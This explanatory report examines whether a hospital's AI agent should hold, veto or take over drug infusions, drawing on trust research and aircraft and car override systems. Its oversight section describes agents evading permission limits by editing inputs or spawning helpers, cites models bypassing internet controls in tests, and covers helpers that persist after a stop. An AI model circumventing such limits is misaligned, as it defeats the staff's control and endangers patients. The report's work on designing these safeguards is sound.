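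The opposite failure is to ignore a machine that has raised too many false alarms. In the earlier example, only 8.7% of the agent's holds were correct. If a nurse dealt with ten holds, there would be about a 40% chance that all ten were wrong. If she confirmed every held order without reading it, she would be right 91% of the time, but every dangerous order the agent had stopped would reach a patient. Kox notes that people who trust a system too little may disable it.

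If the agent has a veto, a nurse can't dismiss the alarm, but she might borrow another pump or ask for the drug in a form the agent does not check. The hospital should look for such workarounds as well as measure how quickly nurses confirm holds.

A nurse may click through every hold because most are false alarms, and also stop checking her own entries because she expects the agent to catch any serious error. False alarms probably affect mostly how she responds to an alarm, while missed errors, if she learns of them, affect how far she assumes an entry is correct when there is no alarm. Asking her how much she trusts the agent would not separate these two effects.

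### Cues when reliance does not fit reliability

A warning at the moment of decision might help people who keep relying on a machine after it has become unreliable. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or checked the picture themselves. In good weather the drone was right 90% of the time. After six checkpoints a storm began, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%, while people who checked the pictures themselves were still right more than 80% of the time.

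The method compares three probabilities: the machine's chance of success, the person's chance of success alone, and the person's estimate of the machine's chance, which is their trust. Trust is hard to observe, so Okamura and Yamada infer it from choices. If someone uses the machine, they presumably think it will do better than they would. If they are wrong, they are over-trusting it. The program showed a cue when a participant chose the drone in the storm after already doing so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

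| Cue | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm | Correct inspections in the storm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Participants who received no cue hardly changed their behaviour, even though an on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout and they could see and hear the storm. An infusion agent that displays its confidence beside each decision could have the same problem, because even an accurate number may not prompt the nurse to act.

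The most effective cue was a message saying that the participant's choice "might not be a good idea". Participants who received it inspected by hand almost three times as often as those without a cue. The increase in correct inspections was not statistically significant, but the improvement in a measure of how well people distinguished potholes from sound road was. If people are right 86% of the time by hand and the drone is right 50% of the time, the shift to manual inspection should raise accuracy from about 58% to 73%, which is close to what happened. The experiment was probably too small to confirm the gain, and only 116 of the 194 participants inspected enough checkpoints to be counted.

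The experiment does not show whether the message made people think again or whether they just obeyed it. To find out, researchers would also have to show the message at the wrong times. If people abandoned a reliable drone whenever the message appeared, they would still be showing automation bias, but toward the message instead of the drone.

A hospital would also need to know when its agent had become less reliable than its staff. The researchers in the experiment set the drone's reliability themselves, whereas a hospital might be able to use delayed laboratory results as a sign. But if the hospital can detect these delays reliably, it can also reduce the agent's authority from a veto to a warning until the results arrive, which would protect patients even if the nurse never noticed the cue. A cue is more useful for a hold, because the nurse still has a decision to make.

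### How well questionnaires predict reliance

Researchers most often measure trust in AI with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, and usually treat it as measuring one thing. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Brühlmann and colleagues (2024) gave it to 1,485 people who had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The answers fitted two factors, trust and distrust, better than one. With a single total, a nurse who finds an AI agent dependable but is also wary of it could get the same middling score as someone who has no opinion.

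Even a sound measure of trust may not predict reliance. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, lists a study by Wang and Yin in which reported trust rose but reliance did not change, and one by Rechkemmer and Yin in which both rose. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) points out that people can also rely on a machine they do not trust.

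Propensity to trust, a person's general readiness to trust, is a worse predictor. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found it did not predict reliance on AI assistance. In Kroon's experiment, propensity to trust robots had a correlation of −0.06 with trust in RescueBot after two minutes of play. With 30 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.3. That correlation is between two questionnaires, while the −0.17 from the first-aid study is between trust and an outcome that also depended on the participant's skill. Neither measures reliance itself, so the committee could not use either to forecast how often a nurse will dismiss a hold.

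*Adjust for Trust* proposes a more specific measure. It counts how often participants switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer was different. Cases of agreement reveal little about reliance, because the person would have given that answer anyway. Participants also report their trust in the assistant after each problem, and the researchers expected those with higher recent trust to switch more often. The hospital could do the same in a trial by asking nurses to record their own judgement of an order before they see the agent's, and counting how often they change it when the two conflict.

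### What trust measures are good for

Trust questionnaires can help a hospital introduce an agent. If one ward reports much more distrust than another, the committee can ask why, and may learn about a badly worded alarm or a run of false holds. Acceptance matters because people may bypass a good system if they don't trust it. For example, a fighter pilot who distrusts automatic recovery might look for a way to switch it off.

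Surveys can also guide training if their questions are specific enough. A hospital could ask nurses how many of the agent's next ten holds on noradrenaline they expect to be right, rather than whether they trust the agent, and compare the answers with the hospital's records. A nurse who says nine when the true figure is two needs different training from one who says none. The comparison tests the nurse's trust rather than the agent, because the hospital must already know the true figure.

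People can trust a machine for reasons unrelated to its error rate, so high trust does not show that an agent deserves authority. Grace and colleagues found similar levels of trust after success and failure, and Nayyar and Wagner changed how many people followed a robot by changing how it moved. Staff also see too few errors to judge the rate from experience. Suppose a nurse enters 2,000 orders a year and works with one of the two agents compared earlier, at the error rates in the more favourable example. Agent A would wrongly stop about four of her orders a year, and agent B about one every two and a half years. Agent A would miss one of her dangerous orders about every ten years, and agent B about every two and a half years, and she might never hear about these misses.

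She would therefore judge the agents almost entirely by their needless interruptions, and would probably prefer agent B. Under the costs used earlier, agent B would be the right choice for vetoes but the wrong one for holds.

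## The record of machines that already override people

The infusion agent has no record of overriding people in practice, but some simpler machines do. Fighter jets, airliners, cars and small aircraft carry systems that steer, brake or land without waiting for the person in charge. Investigators have studied these systems' worst failures in detail. The systems all follow fixed rules, so some lessons from their record may not apply to an agent built on a language model.

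### Ground collision avoidance in fighter jets

The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which can happen when a pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high acceleration. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots.

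Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works.

1. It uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's flight path over the map.
3. It works out the profile of the ground that the aircraft could reach.
4. It compares the path with the profile to see whether a collision is imminent.
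5. If so, it waits until the last moment, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear.

Engineers defined the last moment by having pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier designers had defined a needless activation by height above the ground, but these tests showed that time worked better. Pilots accepted an automatic pull-up if it was as hard as one they would fly themselves and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the point where it would just clear the ground.

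The system has a 1.5-second window in which to start the pull-up, and an aircraft flying at 600 miles an hour travels about 400 metres in that time. It must act within the window because the pilot regards an earlier pull-up as a nuisance and a later one is too late to prevent a crash. Errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted manoeuvre must therefore add up to less than 1.5 seconds.

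Waiting also makes the system more likely to be right. Most pilots heading towards a ridge ten seconds away are about to turn, but one who still hasn't turned by the last second is probably in trouble. The pull-up still works at that point, so the delay does little harm. The infusion agent rarely has a comparable moment, because heparin starts to do harm gradually and a patient in shock gets worse with every minute without noradrenaline.

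### The rule against nuisance activations

According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, the designers gave the system three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting the system's purpose last may seem odd, because by the threshold formula a crash is so much worse than a needless pull-up that even a fairly low probability of collision would justify acting.

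A needless automatic pull-up wastes a few seconds and can spoil a combat manoeuvre. Pilots who find the system annoying can also switch it off and lose its protection on later flights, as they had already done with ground-proximity warnings. A study for the Defense Department in 2005–06 found that the rate of crashes into the ground had not fallen despite numerous warning systems. Besides giving false alarms, the warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one might misread them or pull the wrong way.

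True emergencies are also very rare. More than 600 F-16s have the system, according to Lockheed Martin, and it has saved roughly one of them a year. If each aircraft flies 200 times a year, there are about 120,000 flights for each save. If the system pulled up needlessly on one flight in 1,000, pilots would experience about 120 false takeovers for every real one.

### Whether the pilot may always override it

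Pilots insisted on having final authority over their aircraft, and the test team at first let them override the system at any time. NASA's Mark Skoog, quoted by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, said the team changed its mind because in some tests the aircraft lost hundreds of feet of altitude when a pilot pushed against the automatic pull-up for 0.3 seconds. A disoriented pilot is especially likely to push the wrong way.

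The final design blocks the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during the recovery, which prevents him from interfering with that part of it by accident. He can still pull up harder, within the aircraft's limits, and he can cancel the whole manoeuvre with a switch at the base of the control stick or by pushing with 19 pounds of force.

Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that a trainee from an allied nation lost consciousness in an F-16 and Auto GCAS flew the aircraft clear. Lockheed Martin describes what appears to be the same flight, and says the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. His input would not have helped if the system had been designed to ignore him completely.

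A hospital could apply the same distinction when an agent takes over the pump. If a nurse brushes a button while leaning over the patient, the dose should not change halfway through, but she should have one obvious control that stops the agent and gives the pump back to her.

### What test pilots said about trusting it

Before the Air Force introduced the system, Koltai, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with it (*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*). They asked the pilots to plot their first and latest levels of trust against how capable they thought the system was, and 11 did. Those 11 tended to start with too little trust and end slightly below the line where trust matched capability. Koltai and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as healthy scepticism, which may come from the pilots' training.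 They say it could also reflect the danger of trusting the system too much or a lack of experience with it.

The graph is weaker evidence of calibrated trust than it looks. Both axes show the pilot's opinion, and the pilots marked their initial trust from memory. A pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still appear exactly on the line. To test calibration, the researchers would have had to compare trust with the system's measured error rate.

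The interviews are more useful for explaining why pilots found the system acceptable. Lyons and colleagues report that pilots cared most that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests, its use of a manoeuvre they already knew, and the two arrowheads on the cockpit display that move towards each other as the pull-up approaches. About two-thirds were comfortable with level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer does the whole job and then informs the person. Those with the least experience of the system gave the lowest ratings.

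Some pilots wanted the arrowheads because a pilot who sees them closing can pull up himself, but others feared that pilots would use them to judge how low they could fly. Three of the 15 said that having the system would change how pilots fly, and one said it had made him more comfortable flying lower. Koltai and colleagues consider this a possible form of misuse. It is similar to a nurse no longer checking her entries. If pilots take more risks, the system could prevent many crashes and still save fewer aircraft than its designers predicted.

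Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that test pilots who worked on the project may also have viewed the system more favourably than others would. Many of them praised it for helping their colleagues but did not mention any benefit to themselves. Operational pilots were the right population to ask, and Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, describes a four-year study of them that the Air Force began after the system entered service.

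### How many pilots it has saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* has the latest count from a US government body, crediting the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports the company's figures.

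Even a count this small depends on judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents in the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one, on the advice of a Defense Department safety office that reviewed them.

- **Alaska, 2020.** A disoriented pilot rolled his aircraft past vertical and dived at about 600 miles an hour. The system took over and recovered the aircraft about 2,600 feet above the ground. Both sides count this one.
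- **The Pacific, 2021.** A pilot who was looking for another aircraft dived towards the sea, and the system took over and righted his jet.
- **Gulf of Mexico, 2016.** The system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered by himself.

The 2016 incident may well have been a save, but it was a successful warning, so it is not evidence about takeovers. The 2021 incident was a save only if the pilot would not have noticed in time. The F-22 version makes this harder to judge because it triggers at a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, while the F-16 version calculates whether the aircraft can still clear the terrain. A hospital that counts "harm prevented" by its infusion agent will have the same problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the override.

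The counts also leave out needless pull-ups, crashes that the system failed to prevent, and the hours flown. They are good evidence that the system can save a pilot, but they do not give either of its error rates. The often-quoted figure of 98% is the share of past ground collisions that the designers expected it to prevent.

The flight tests are more informative about error rates. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one series included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. If all 1,600 had succeeded and were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.2%. But 141 hours without a needless pull-up would show only that they happen less than about once every 47 hours, and pilots would find a rate that high intolerable. Testers can find missed overrides quickly by staging dives, but they need many hours of ordinary flying to find false ones.

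Armed forces evidently find the record persuasive. Auto GCAS went into the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft. The system took 30 years to go from the first research in 1984 to service in 2014. The early version measured height with a radar altimeter and worked only in a limited range of flight conditions, and engineers did not settle the nuisance criterion until 1997.

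### Conflicting orders at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board both. Each aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two aircraft with TCAS get too close, their systems exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS only advises the pilots, who fly the manoeuvre themselves.

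The controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian crew's TCAS told them to climb, and the DHL crew's TCAS told them to descend. The controller did not know about either instruction and repeated his order. The Russian crew followed the controller, the DHL crew followed TCAS, and the two aircraft collided as both descended.

The German investigators found that the rules on whether to follow the controller or TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian crew's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, so the crew had reason to think they should follow the controller. The controller was working two stations alone, and part of his own collision warning system was out of service for maintenance.

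TCAS worked as designed in both aircraft, and its advice to climb would probably have prevented the collision if the crew had followed it. But its advice to one crew was sound only if the other crew obeyed too. The same conflict between TCAS and a controller had nearly caused two Japan Airlines aircraft to collide in January 2001. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite.

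Testing the machine's reliability would not have revealed this problem, because it arose from how the machine and the people around it interacted. If the infusion agent stops a drug while a senior doctor on the phone tells the nurse to give it, the nurse needs to know already whose instruction to follow. The doctor also needs to know that the agent has intervened, whereas the controller did not know that the machine had.

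### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise more at steep angles. To make the plane handle like the older aircraft, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing meant MCAS to act rarely and without the pilots noticing.

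The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used switches on the control wheel to raise it, and about five seconds after he released them, MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

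Each push was limited, and the pilots could reverse it. The danger came from repetition, because the software reset after every correction and pushed again from the new position. Engineers who had assessed only a single push would have underestimated the effect of repeated ones.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and expected crews to recognise the problem as a runaway tail motor and cut the power with two switches, as a different Lion Air crew did on the same aircraft the day before the crash. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The pilots had to diagnose a fault in a system they had never heard of while several warnings were going off at once.

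A cut-off is of limited use if the person cannot undo what the machine has already done. Before the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and repeated the instruction to use the cut-off switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but at high speed they could not turn the tail by hand. They restored electrical power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the aircraft to fly again after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than a small amount. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never so strongly that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. Pilots also train for its failure.

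For the infusion agent, the closest equivalent of the faulty sensor is a wrong patient weight in the chart. Suppose the agent reduces a dose because of that weight, the nurse restores the dose, and five minutes later the agent reads the same weight and reduces it again. Each of the agent's decisions follows from the data, but the second ignores the nurse's correction. The agent should need new evidence before it overrides the same order again.

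### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking has the largest field record of these systems because millions of cars have it. Cameras, radar or both detect an obstacle, the car usually warns the driver, and it brakes if the driver does too little. Researchers can compare crash rates in cars with and without the system, whereas a dozen fighter jets are too few for such a comparison.

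In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars without the system. Cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often. Inagaki and Sheridan's formula predicts that braking will do better than warning. If detection was equally good in both groups, these figures suggest that drivers responded to the warning in time in a little over half of cases.

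The same study found that cars with automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often. If a car would otherwise hit the car in front as often as it was hit from behind, its total number of such crashes falls by 15%, much less than the headline figure. The study does not show how many of the extra crashes followed a needless stop, since a justified stop can also surprise the driver behind.

Automatic brakes do sometimes activate needlessly. In 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 drivers complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. Complaints are a poor measure of how often this happens, because most people who experience one harmless jolt never report it. Needless braking could also be frequent despite the good crash record, if few of these incidents cause a crash.

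The regulator issued a rule in 2024 that requires automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians, including in the dark. The rule has two tests for false activation: driving over a steel plate in the road and passing between two parked cars. The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in a federal court in January 2025, so neither the deadline nor the requirements are certain to survive.

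The two false-activation tests can catch a system with an obvious fault, but they cannot show how often a car will brake needlessly in a year of driving. A staged test of the infusion agent with only two safe orders has the same weakness.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland takes over far more than the other systems. It is for small aircraft whose only pilot can no longer fly, and the FAA first approved it in 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure.

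The system chooses an airport by weighing distance, weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. It flies there, announces the emergency to controllers by synthetic voice, lowers the landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. It cannot take instructions from controllers, who have to move other aircraft out of its way. A pilot who recovers can cancel it by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

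Garmin confirmed the system's first use in a real emergency after a Beechcraft King Air landed near Denver on 20 December 2025, and the FAA confirmed that the system had been active. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the aircraft lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system started automatically. They could have cancelled it, but they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed, so they left it on and monitored it.

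The synthetic voice nevertheless told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. The message was wrong but did no harm, because controllers would have cleared the way in either case. On a ward, a false message from the infusion agent that "the nurse is not responding" could bring in people who then take the wrong action.

One successful landing is encouraging but leaves the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 95%. It was also an easier case than the one Autoland exists for, because two conscious pilots could have stepped in. Confidence in the system has to come mainly from test landings. Still, a passenger with no other way to land would be right to press the button even if the system often failed. A nurse or doctor is almost always available in place of the infusion agent, so the agent has to meet a much higher standard.

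### How the systems compare

| | Task | Basis for acting | How long it acts | How the person regains control | Evidence before use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto GCAS | One pull-up | Navigation data and a stored map | Seconds | Automatically, or with a switch | Decades of development, including about 1,600 recoveries in one test series |
| TCAS | Advice to climb or descend | Signals exchanged with the other aircraft | Under a minute | Never loses it | Simulations and trials on airliners |
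| MCAS, original version | Pushing the nose down | One sensor | Up to about nine seconds, repeatedly | Briefly with one set of switches, for good with another | Tests that left out the other alarms |
| Emergency braking | Braking | Camera, radar or both | A few seconds | Usually with the accelerator or steering wheel | Carmakers' own tests |
| Autoland | A whole diversion and landing | Satellite navigation and other instruments | Many minutes | With the autopilot button | FAA certification, including test landings |

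MCAS had about the simplest job in the table, but it was unsafe because it relied on one sensor, activated repeatedly and confused the pilots who had to stop it. Autoland has the broadest job, yet its authority is easier to justify because it normally acts when nobody else can. The committee should therefore be wary of a vendor whose only defense of a veto is that the agent has a narrow task.

More sensors help only if they fail independently. Auto GCAS combines satellite and inertial navigation, but if its stored map lacks a new tower, the system won't account for the tower even when both give the correct position. The hospital has the same problem if several of its systems copy a patient's weight from one form.

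The table also combines two parts of reversibility, which are whether people can regain control and whether they can undo the effects of the override. A driver can regain control of a braking car in a moment, but the car behind may already have hit it. The Ethiopian pilots had stopped MCAS and still could not get the tail back into position. A nurse can restart a drug pump at once, but the patient has already gone minutes without noradrenaline.

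### What carries over to a general-purpose agent

The method behind the nuisance criterion would also work well here. The committee could show pharmacists a series of unfolding cases, ask them when they would step in, and forbid the agent to act before that point. It could use their disagreements to estimate how wide the acceptable window is. The agent would still need to act before the harm became irreversible, and for some drugs the committee might find that no time meets both conditions.

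The lessons of Überlingen and the 737 MAX also apply, because they concern people as much as software. Staff have to know that the agent exists, what it can do, how to stop it, and whose instruction takes priority. If anything, this is harder to teach for an agent that can act in many ways than for a system with one manoeuvre.

The reliability of these machines does not carry over to AI agents. Auto GCAS gives the same response whenever it receives the same inputs, and engineers can list those inputs and calculate whether an aircraft will clear a ridge. An agent that reads charts and messages can respond differently to two descriptions of the same patient. Nobody can list everything it might read, and no equation determines whether a doctor was right to exceed a dose limit.

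Flying and driving also have a default action that is usually safe. Pulling up rarely harms a fighter jet and braking rarely harms a car, so the designers of systems that override pilots and drivers could concentrate on when to act. But stopping an infusion can be as dangerous as letting it run, so an agent has to know which is safer before it acts.

The record is also somewhat selective. Auto GCAS went into service only after engineers had spent 30 years removing its faults, and the ideas they abandoned have no saves or crashes to count. A vendor who cites the success of Auto GCAS to support a new agent is comparing a finished product with a first version.

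The comparison is fairer if the hospital gives the agent less to decide. Consider a fixed rule that holds any heparin infusion set to more than five times the rate the doctor ordered. It needs only two numbers, and it behaves the same way after the vendor updates the language model. The hospital can also test it on every past order. The rule would catch the tenfold error, but it would not help with the noradrenaline, where the rate matches the order and the only question is whether the doctor is right.

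## How limits and human checks on an overriding agent are designed

A fixed rule that can only hold heparin infusions needs few safeguards. An agent that also judges the noradrenaline order needs more freedom, and the hospital has to limit the damage when the agent misjudges. An oversight mechanism is a technical limit or human check that can prevent, stop or reverse an agent's action. The hospital will need several, since each relies on something that may be missing in an emergency, such as a free colleague or a working network.

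### Permissions the agent cannot change

The simplest limit is a list of the commands that a device accepts from the agent. An infusion pump, for example, might accept "pause" but not "set rate". Software outside the agent checks every command against the list, so the limit holds whatever the agent has concluded about the patient. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to change rates is much weaker, because it relies on the agent to interpret and follow it.

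The list fails if the agent can get the same result another way. An agent that cannot set a rate might still edit the patient's weight, from which the pump calculates the rate. It could also pass the job to another program with wider permissions. New Business notes that agents can create such helpers themselves. The hospital therefore has to restrict everything that affects the pump and give any helper no more access than the agent has. It also has to watch for attempts to get around the limits. Gulf News reports that OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet during tests in July 2026, although these were research models with reduced safeguards.

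Permissions can also outlast the reason for them. In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to give agents the least access they need for the shortest time, and to revoke any extra access when the task ends, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. For a takeover, the hospital could issue a credential that lets the agent control one pump for ten minutes. The credential might expire while the patient still needs help, so the pump needs a safe rate to fall back on.

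### A hold that expires

When the agent holds an order, a timer starts. A nurse or pharmacist who needs longer to check the order can renew the hold. If nobody does, the pump releases the order when the timer runs out. The timer has to run outside the agent, and only a person may renew the hold, because an agent that could renew it every five minutes would have a veto that nobody had granted. The pump should also enforce the earlier rule against overriding the same order twice without new evidence.

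An expiring hold fails when staff learn to wait it out. If most holds are false alarms and reading the chart takes three minutes, a busy nurse may let every hold lapse, and the heparin error will reach the patient five minutes late. The pump's log shows what share of holds ran out without a decision, and a high share means that many orders are going unreviewed.

### A second approver

The hospital could require two people to agree before anyone releases a held order or lifts a veto. In an invented example, a nurse and a pharmacist can each respond within five minutes 80% of the time, and each wrongly releases 10% of the dangerous orders she reviews. Their availability and their mistakes are independent. If both must agree, 64% of orders get two reviews in time, and the pair wrongly release 1% of the dangerous orders they review. If either is allowed to release an order alone, 96% get a review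 in time, but the pair could wrongly release up to 19% of the dangerous ones, because one person's mistake is enough to release an order.

Getting a second person's approval takes time, so it suits a chemotherapy order for tomorrow morning much better than a drug for a patient who is collapsing. The check is also much less useful if both people rely on the same incorrect patient weight. The EU's AI Act requires this kind of check for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

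### A simple monitor with a safe action

During a takeover, the agent may change a dose before anyone has time to review it. Runtime assurance puts a simple monitor between the agent and the equipment. The monitor checks each action against a few fixed rules. If an action would break a rule, the monitor replaces it with a safe action from an equally simple backup program. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup independently, even though they cannot verify the language model.

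The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. Its trigger point is

lowest safe value + speed of the fall × (delay in the reading + time the backup needs).

Suppose the agent is lowering a patient's noradrenaline, and the hospital never wants the patient's average blood pressure to drop below 55. The pressure is falling by 6 points a minute, readings arrive 20 seconds late, and a higher dose takes a minute to work. The pressure will fall 8 points below the latest reading before a higher dose takes effect, so the monitor has to intervene when the reading reaches 63. If a network fault delays the readings by two minutes, the trigger point rises to 73. Doctors often aim for about 65 in shock, so the monitor would then intervene on patients whose blood pressure is where their doctors want it.

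Choosing the safe action is also hard. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Stopping noradrenaline is dangerous for a patient in shock, so a better backup is the last rate that a person confirmed. With heparin, however, that rate may be the nurse's tenfold error, and returning to it would undo a correct takeover. The hospital therefore has to choose a backup for each drug.

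According to the same survey, backup components can share software, calibration or power with the parts they protect, so the monitor should have its own blood pressure reading. Even then, the monitor can only enforce fixed rules, so it cannot help judge the noradrenaline order.

### A stop order that reaches delegated work

When a nurse presses "stop" to keep an agent from affecting her patient, closing the agent's program is not enough. The agent may already have scheduled a rate change for 3 a.m., asked the pharmacy for a weaker bag of the drug and started a helper to watch the laboratory results, all of which remain in place after the program closes. Gulf News gives the example of a payment agent that is stopped after sending an instruction to another system. The business still has to find out whether the payment has gone through.

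A system outside the agent should therefore record every task the agent starts, so that one order can cancel queued commands and revoke every helper's access. The hospital can also have each helper check every few seconds that it still has authority, and stop if it gets no reply. This also stops helpers that are missing from the record. However, a network fault then has the same effect as a stop order, which is harmless for a program that reads laboratory results but not for one that controls a pump. A stop order should end the agent's control of the pump and leave the drug running at a safe rate.

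Stopping the agent does not undo the actions it has already completed. Before anyone restarts it, someone has to check which actions it finished, which ones the stop cancelled and which are still unconfirmed. The hospital should decide beforehand who may stop the agent and who may approve a restart.

### Return of control

A takeover can end when its time runs out, the patient recovers or a nurse takes the pump back. If a nurse takes it back, she should get control at once. If the agent is giving up control, the pump should stay at a safe rate until someone accepts control. Otherwise, the nurse and the agent may each assume for a time that the other is in charge.

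The person taking over needs to know the current rate, the rate before the takeover, the reason for the change and any pending commands. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes an automatic journal of everything an agent does while it is active. The full journal is useful for an inquiry, but a nurse at the bedside needs the last few entries.

She may also accept control without reading them. The pump could have her enter the rate she wants instead of pressing "accept". This takes a few more seconds, but she has to decide on a dose, and the pump can warn her if the rate she enters is very different from the current one.

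### If nobody answers

The hospital has to decide in advance what happens when a hold runs out and nobody has reviewed the order. If orders go ahead by default, the heparin error reaches the patient, but if they stay blocked, the patient in shock gets no noradrenaline. The better default depends on how much of the harm a late reviewer could still undo.

Let *p* be the probability that the order is harmful. Let *B′* be the harm that remains if a bad order runs until someone corrects it, and *C′* the harm that remains if a good order stays blocked until then. The order should stay blocked when

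*p* > *C′* / (*B′* + *C′*).

This is the earlier threshold for overriding, except that it excludes any harm the person who arrives can reverse. The figures below are invented.

| Order | *B′* | *C′* | Keep blocking if the chance of harm is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heparin | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Routine antibiotic | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Noradrenaline for shock | 5 | 40 | 89% |
| Potassium for a dangerously low level | 50 | 40 | 44% |

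The typical alarm in the earlier example was right 8.7% of the time. At that rate, an unanswered heparin order should stay blocked, because a serious bleed may be permanent and a late start is usually easy to make up. The noradrenaline order should go ahead, because the effects of too much wear off within minutes once someone slows the infusion, whereas low blood pressure can cause lasting brain damage.

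The potassium order should also go ahead if nobody answers the hold, but a mistake either way can't be undone, because both too much and too little potassium can stop the heart. Even the better default results in an average of 4.3 units of harm per unanswered hold, compared with 1.8 for heparin and 0.4 for noradrenaline. For such orders, the hospital gains more from making sure someone answers than from choosing the right default.

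The lack of an answer can change *p*. If the doctor and nurse aren't responding because they are trying to revive the patient, a very high dose of noradrenaline is more likely to be deliberate. If nobody responds about a heparin order during a shift change, the silence doesn't make the order more likely to be deliberate.

A hold that continues when nobody answers is effectively a veto, so the hospital should use that default only for orders it would let the agent veto. A hold that lapses when nobody answers only delays the order, but even a five-minute delay could harm a patient in shock. For noradrenaline, the timer would have to be so short that a warning might work just as well. To run the drug at the usual maximum during the hold, as suggested earlier, the agent would need authority to take over.

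Operators of AI systems often have an agent stop when nobody responds. Gulf News reports that for its most severe alerts, OpenAI says staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping is a sensible default there because pausing a research run mostly wastes computing time, while nobody can recall data that an agent has already sent out. The agent may still have half an hour to do damage before the pause. A hospital that used the same rule for infusions would be assuming that pausing one does as little harm as pausing a research run.

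### Authority in stages

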